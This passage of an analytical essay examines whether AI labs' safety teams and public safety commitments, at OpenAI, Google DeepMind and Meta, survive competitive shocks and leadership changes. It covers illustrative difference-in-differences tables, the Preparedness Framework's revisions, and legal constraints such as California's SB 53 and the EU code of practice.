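Timing is weak evidence that competition caused a change, because competitive shocks are common in this industry. If they occur at random twice a year on average, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one falls in the five months before any given date. Google merged its laboratories almost five months after ChatGPT's release, so the reporting on its motives is much better evidence than the dates.

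The share listing also differs from a rival's launch because OpenAI's leaders decided to prepare for it. They were therefore partly responsible for any pressure it put on safety teams.

Hassabis's case is the most disputed. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to serious underperformance with a "huge reorg" and by redistributing computing power. Such a response would explain both his move and the transfer of the responsibility team. But Google denied that Gemini's results had anything to do with the change of leadership. 凤凰网's *谷歌AI人事地震内幕* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Semafor, cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that he had considered the move for at least a year and that nobody forced him out.

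If they are right, he was already thinking about it before Gemini 3 came out, and well before Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. The missed deadlines may have affected when he left, but they can't have given him the idea.

### How the comparison can blame the wrong person

In this invented example, lab A gives safety researchers 10 per cent of its computing power. In March its new model fails, and the chief executive takes half of the researchers' share to repair it. In April the board appoints a new chief executive, who leaves the share at 5 per cent. The comparison labs have no such failure, and the average share they give safety researchers falls from 8 to 7 per cent over the year.

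| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| Comparison labs | 8% | 7% | −1 point |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −4 points |
| Lab A if the old leader had stayed | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| True effect of the new leader | | | 0 points |

The estimate blames the new chief executive for four points that the lab had lost before the appointment. In general:

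estimate = L + (S_A − S_C)

The estimate is L + (S_A − S_C), where L is the leader's true effect, S_A is the change that everything else produced at lab A, and S_C is the corresponding change at the comparison labs. Here the estimate is 0 + (−5 − (−1)) = −4. Even if the new leader had restored one point, the estimate would still have been −3.

The error grows when one lab's failure benefits its rivals. If lab A's customers moved to its rivals, and the rivals used the extra money to raise their safety share by one point instead of lowering it by one, the estimate would be −6. Gemini 3 affected labs in opposite ways, strengthening Google's position and alarming OpenAI.

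Monthly figures would solve the problem in the example by showing that lab A made the cut in March. Outsiders rarely have such figures, but four rougher checks can help separate the effects of a shock from those of a new leader.

### Did safety work change before the leader did?

A new leader can't have caused cuts made before they had any influence. Google's ethics teams were already losing staff and influence before the merger, so competition explains those losses better than the merger does.

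Competition with ChatGPT doesn't explain every change, because Google pushed out Timnit Gebru two years before ChatGPT existed. Microsoft also made its largest cut to the ethics team before ChatGPT's release, when its managers were pursuing a commercial opportunity and not yet responding to a rival's success.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team 19 months before Wang arrived, so he had no part in it. This check of timing is harder to apply to Google DeepMind in 2026, because Koray Kavukcuoglu already oversaw Gemini before Hassabis stepped down. A change in safety work in, say, May 2026 could have been Kavukcuoglu's doing even though it would have come before his promotion.

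### Did other long-term research suffer as much?

A lab racing its competitors has reason to cut any research that won't improve its products soon. If safety research loses 40 per cent of its computing power and other exploratory research loses 35 per cent, only the difference of five percentage points needs an explanation specific to safety.

OpenAI's record suggests that many areas of its research were short of resources. The Irish Times cites 10 current and former employees who said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers outside that area often had their requests for computing power refused, or got too little to test their ideas. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also felt neglected. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left in January 2026 after failing to get more staff and computing power for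 work on models that keep learning after training.

These complaints resemble those of the Superalignment team, although Tworek's project had nothing to do with safety. They make it more plausible that OpenAI refused the safety researchers' requests because their work was slow to produce results. But the complaints date from 2025 and early 2026, after Superalignment closed in May 2024. To show that OpenAI treated the team like everyone else, we would need the budgets of other exploratory teams from the winter before it closed.

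Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and cited hundreds of projects. Both sides may be right if OpenAI counts work on an "automated researcher", one of its main goals, as long-term research. The label would then cover both projects the company was eager to fund and projects it turned down, so the comparison with safety work would depend on which ones an investigator chose.

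In October 2025, Meta cut jobs at its research laboratory FAIR but not on the team that trained its largest models. This fits a shift towards products better than hostility to safety.

However, the check can miss a new leader's influence. A leader who dislikes all slow research will cut safety work by the same proportion as the rest, so the cuts will look like a result of competition.

### Did labs with stable leaders make the same cuts?

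Meta also faced competition from ChatGPT, but Mark Zuckerberg stayed in charge. The company reorganized its AI teams in 2023 to speed up their work, according to Axios, and broke up its Responsible AI team that November. This weakens the case that the merger caused the losses at Google.

Anthropic responded differently to competition. Three months after Gemini 3 came out, it dropped its promise to pause, but its safety teams apparently kept growing. If competition alone determined what happened to safety staff, Anthropic would probably have cut them too.

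The same news can put very different amounts of pressure on two labs. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without it. If so, Google had more freedom than its rivals to protect safety work when its models fell behind. 凤凰网 reports that Google's revenue had grown by 24 per cent in the latest quarter, which supports this view. But heavy spending had turned its free cash flow negative for the first time since 2004, so Google was under some financial pressure too.

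### Did safety work recover when the pressure eased?

If competitive pressure alone caused a cut, the company should restore the work once the pressure eases. Google's pressure eased in November 2025, when Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals' models, but there is no public sign that Google rebuilt the Responsible Innovation team. This is only weak evidence against competition as the cause, because Google's lead was short and companies seldom rebuild a dispersed team in a few months.

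The growth of DeepMind's alignment team is stronger evidence against the competition theory, because the team nearly doubled while Google was still trying to catch up with OpenAI. Competition may have put pressure on the reviewers who could delay a product but not on the researchers who studied future systems.

OpenAI's code red was supposed to be temporary. Altman postponed advertising and other projects meant to earn money, according to Fortune (2025), so safety was not the only work delayed. By July 2026 the company had a popular new model, GPT-5.6, and the response likely came as a relief, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. That same month, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research head. No emergency clearly required the change, though the company was also preparing to list its shares.

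OpenAI gave its safety work more computing power after the attack on Hugging Face, although competition hadn't eased. Commercial pressure evidently doesn't prevent a lab from putting more resources into safety when its leaders see a strong enough reason.

### Leaders choose how to respond

A competitive shock forces a company to react, but its leaders can usually still choose what to give up. In December 2025 Altman chose to delay advertising, although this made it harder for OpenAI to meet its financial targets. A leader who can postpone revenue can also decide whether to protect a safety team. When Tworek asked for more resources, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with his approach. A different chief scientist might have granted the request under the same competitive pressure.

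Competition and leadership can therefore both cause the same cut. These invented figures show the change in a lab's safety share in four situations.

| Change in safety share | No shock | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Old leader stays | 0 points | −1 point |
| New leader takes over | 0 points | −3 points |

Suppose the lab faces a competitive shock under a new leader and loses three points. It would have lost nothing without the shock and one point under the old leader, so the shock made a difference of three points and the new leader a difference of two. These add up to five because two of the points were lost only because both causes were present, and those two are counted twice. In this case, the cut can't be divided into a percentage due to competition and a percentage due to the leader.

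The example also shows why a leader's effect may be invisible in years without a shock. An investigator who compared the two leaders in such years would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter who runs the lab.

Companies also choose leaders with competition in mind. A source cited by Cai said that senior people in Google's cloud business welcomed Kavukcuoglu's promotion and expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented. If Google promoted him for that reason, and he later gives safety work fewer resources than Hassabis would have, both the competition and the choice of successor will have caused the cut. Facing the same competition, Pichai could have appointed someone with other priorities or limited what the new head could change.

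## Do safety commitments outlast the leaders who made them?

A public promise is a way to limit in advance what leaders can give up under pressure. Four promises from OpenAI and Google are old enough to check. OpenAI's pledge of computing power and Google's plan to hire ethics researchers were promises of resources. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's pledge on weapons were written rules.

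### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The pledge did not include computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of it. Nor was that amount reserved for the Superalignment team, since it was meant for the whole problem, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

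The announcement also gave no timetable. A source told Kahn that the team never learned which of several interpretations applied. In this table, 100 units stand for the work that all the computing power secured by July 2023 could do in a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
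| Most of it in the last year | 1–2 | 14–17 | 20 |

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If so, when OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, it had fallen short under the first two readings of its commitment but was on schedule under the third.

The pledge's four-year period runs until July 2027, and there is no public record of OpenAI withdrawing the pledge or accounting for it. The company has since added so much computing power that its alignment research may already use more than a fifth of the 2023 amount. That would satisfy the pledge's wording, but too late for the researchers who had planned their work around it.

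The shortage began before the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Sam Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI made the pledge and when it refused the team's requests.

### The Preparedness Framework and its heads

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, a month after the crisis. The framework set four levels of risk, from low to critical, and allowed the release of a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or below. The Preparedness team, then under Aleksander Madry, was to test the models and maintain the document.

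Madry led the team for about nine months, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, for about eight. Obsolete reported that by April 2025 OpenAI had distributed the work among several teams. OpenAI was still advertising for a new head that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Dylan Scandinaro took the job in February 2026 and moved to other work about five months later. The post seems to have been empty for longer than anyone held it.

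The framework remained in place during the gap in leadership. Candela had helped prepare a second version, which OpenAI published in April 2025, and the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, took charge of governance. The group changes its leader every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would slow development of Astra, a major model, until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. By then all three heads had left the post. This is the best evidence from the four promises that a commitment can outlast the people who wrote it. But the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier had given OpenAI other reasons for caution, so the framework alone may not have been enough to slow Astra.

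### Google's promises on staff and weapons

In May 2021, three months after taking over Google's responsible AI research, Marian Croak said the company would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 people and increase their funding, but she set no deadline. A year later, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* reported that Google had declined to give a timetable or staff numbers. Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical AI team that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said her teams were still growing.

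Both statements could be true if growth was slow. Shortly before the promise, Google had combined five or six teams into Croak's organisation, and it moved an accessibility team out of the division, so outsiders would have struggled to know whom to count. But Google never published a figure showing that it had reached 200, and in January 2023 it laid off members of the responsible AI team. Doubts about the promise began while Croak was in charge, not under a successor.

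Google's weapons pledge lasted much longer. Sundar Pichai published it in June 2018 as part of the company's AI Principles, after employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract. Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Nolan reported that Google removed this language in February 2025. Pichai was still chief executive at the time, and Demis Hassabis was still running DeepMind.

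Jen Gennai, who had helped write the principles, left a year before Google removed the pledge, though there is no sign that she could have saved it. Other employees objected to the removal, and Nolan says it led DeepMind staff in London to begin a union drive in May 2026. Google has not restored the pledge.

Keeping a safety commitment can lose a lab customers. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by calling the company a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products.

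### Did the promise or its author go first?

| Commitment | Who made or led it | What happened to it | Time survived | Before or after the author left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power, July 2023 | Altman's company; Sutskever and Leike led the team | Team never got close to 20% and closed in May 2024 | 10 months, until the team closed | Shortfall before Sutskever and Leike left; closure just after; Altman stayed |
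| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Madry's team | Revised in April 2025; still in force | Almost 3 years so far | Outlasted Madry and two later heads |
| 200 ethics staff, May 2021 | Croak | No evidence that Google reached the target | Unclear; in doubt within a year | In doubt before any successor |
| No weapons or unlawful surveillance, June 2018 | Pichai; Gennai helped write it | Removed in February 2025 | 6 years 8 months | Before Pichai left; after Gennai left |

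Both resource promises ran into trouble under the people who made them, and Google withdrew the weapons pledge under the chief executive who published it. The commitment whose leaders changed most often is the one still in force. On this small record, replacing a leader is not the usual way to lose a commitment.

The answer depends partly on who counts as having made the commitment. A chief executive approves it, but a safety researcher often argues for it and then checks that the company keeps it. Gennai's departure and Sutskever's loss of influence each removed someone who might have objected, even though the chief executives stayed.

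### Why did the framework last?

Five features might make a commitment harder to abandon.

| Commitment | Published text | Owner besides the author | Fixed budget | Regular reporting to outsiders | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, but vague | No | No | No | No |
| Preparedness Framework | Yes | Safety Advisory Group and a board committee | No | Test results for major models | Indirect, since 2026 |
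| Ethics staff | No, a public remark | No | No | No | No |
| Weapons pledge | Yes | Ethics reviewers, mostly dispersed in 2024 | Not needed | Google's own progress reports | No |

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, but they rule out some simple explanations. Publishing a commitment is not enough to make it last, because OpenAI published its computing pledge and Google published its weapons pledge, and neither lasted. The law can't explain why the framework lasted through its first two years, since California's rules took effect only in January 2026. None of the four commitments had a fixed budget, so these cases don't show whether one would have helped.

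The framework's most plausible advantage over Superalignment is that it had a committee to look after it when its team had no head. Superalignment had no such backer once Sutskever lost his position. Google dropped the weapons pledge about 13 months after it had moved most of its ethics reviewers to another division, though the military's growing interest in AI could explain the timing equally well.

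More basically, reporting matters because people can't defend a promise they don't know about. "I could never really tell what we had promised," a former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete about the company's safety procedures.

### Do documents survive while resources disappear?

The four cases fit this idea, but they are weak evidence for it. The two written rules lasted for years, while the two resource promises were in trouble within about a year. Even if the type of promise made no difference, the two written rules would outlast both resource promises one time in six. The sample is also biased, because a company that hires the researchers it promised gets little press coverage.

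Comparing the two promises at OpenAI is more informative. The company made them less than six months apart, under the same chief executive, and the people who first led the work on each left those roles in 2024. OpenAI kept the framework but did not provide the promised computing power.

Published frameworks may outlast commitments of resources partly because resources need repeated approval. The Superalignment team had to justify its computing needs again in every quarterly budget. A framework stays in force until someone decides to change it, and that decision is likely to attract attention.

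But the framework was also more useful to the business, because it covered models that OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI might have kept a budget for product testing and dropped a document about distant risks. If so, whether a promise lasts would depend more on its usefulness than on its form.

There are exceptions in both directions. DeepMind's alignment team nearly doubled without any public promise of more staff, and Anthropic dropped a written commitment to pause training. Broken promises are also easier to detect when they include a number. Anyone can ask whether Google has 200 ethics researchers, but deciding whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" reduced a risk takes judgement. Some written commitments may appear to survive only because nobody can show that the company has broken them.

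### The same title with different rules

The framework may not count as a commitment that lasted, because OpenAI can loosen its rules and keep the name. The revision of 15 April 2025 loosened some of them by dropping persuasion, which the first version had tracked as one of four main dangers. In that version, the critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

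OpenAI argued that society as a whole should deal with many of these problems. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, answers that society could not cope with persuasion at the critical level even with advance warning. It adds that a company should track such a danger long before it arrives.

Other parts of the framework became looser too. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He pointed to an earlier promise to test versions of its models trained specifically to be better at dangerous tasks. Such testing can reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss.

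However, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them, and at least one threshold did become stricter. In 2023, one way for a model to reach the critical level for hacking was to be able to find and exploit serious unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model would reach sooner. The new version also made AI self-improvement a separate category.

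The rule on releases changed less than it may seem. In the first version, "high" and "medium" described the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the levels in the second version describe what the model can do. The second version allows OpenAI to release a model with "high" abilities once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The first version would also have allowed this if the safeguards had brought the risk down to "medium".

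How the company applies the rules matters as much as the text. In the same month as the revision, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still rigorous. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a "frontier" model. A leader who wants fewer checks may not need to change the rules if the company can decide that they don't apply.

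OpenAI is now rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of it dates to 2023, and in September the company was still working out how to codify its new training safeguards. A useful test of the next version is whether it still requires OpenAI to halt development if a model reaches the critical level before the company has specified adequate safeguards.

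### What the law now holds in place

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A new chief executive therefore can't abolish or ignore the framework, but can weaken it if the company publishes its reasons.

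The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of more than $40 billion a year by August 2026, according to Constantin, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit by the state may worry the company more.

To meet these duties, OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains its legal commitments. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document's top tier for hacking has the same definition as the critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but unlike that framework, it contains no explicit instruction to halt development. A successor could remove that instruction from the Preparedness Framework without changing the document that California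 law covers.

The legal document does not depend on one safety leader. Seven people or groups, including the head of Preparedness, can propose changes, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. When OpenAI stopped having a separate head of Preparedness two months later, the procedure could continue without one. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly give the committee a veto.

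A new chief executive could withdraw a company from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. But companies that sign use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, so a company that left would have to prove compliance in another way. The act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in sales.

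The code also shows that outside rules can partly reverse a company's decision. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess, and OpenAI included the subject in its legal document 13 months after dropping persuasion from its own framework. But OpenAI did not restore the old thresholds. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

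The third set of constraints applies only to OpenAI, which made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 in return for their agreement not to oppose its restructuring. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before significantly changing this structure.

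A new chief executive can't cancel these commitments alone, and could face legal action for ignoring them. They are also better protected from Altman's influence than under the committee's original design, since he left the committee in 2024 and Zico Kolter became its chair. But the committee's power to stop a release is useful only if its members are willing to use it. Tech Brew, summarising The New Yorker's reporting, says Altman's allies now fill the board that once had the power to dismiss him.

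None of these rules requires a specific number of safety staff or amount of computing power. The EU code comes closest by requiring managers to oversee "appropriate" staff, money and computing power to handle the risks of the company's models. A chief executive who cut the number of people testing a new model from 25 to five might have to defend that decision to regulators. The code would protect a team like Superalignment much less, because its research was about models that OpenAI had not yet built.
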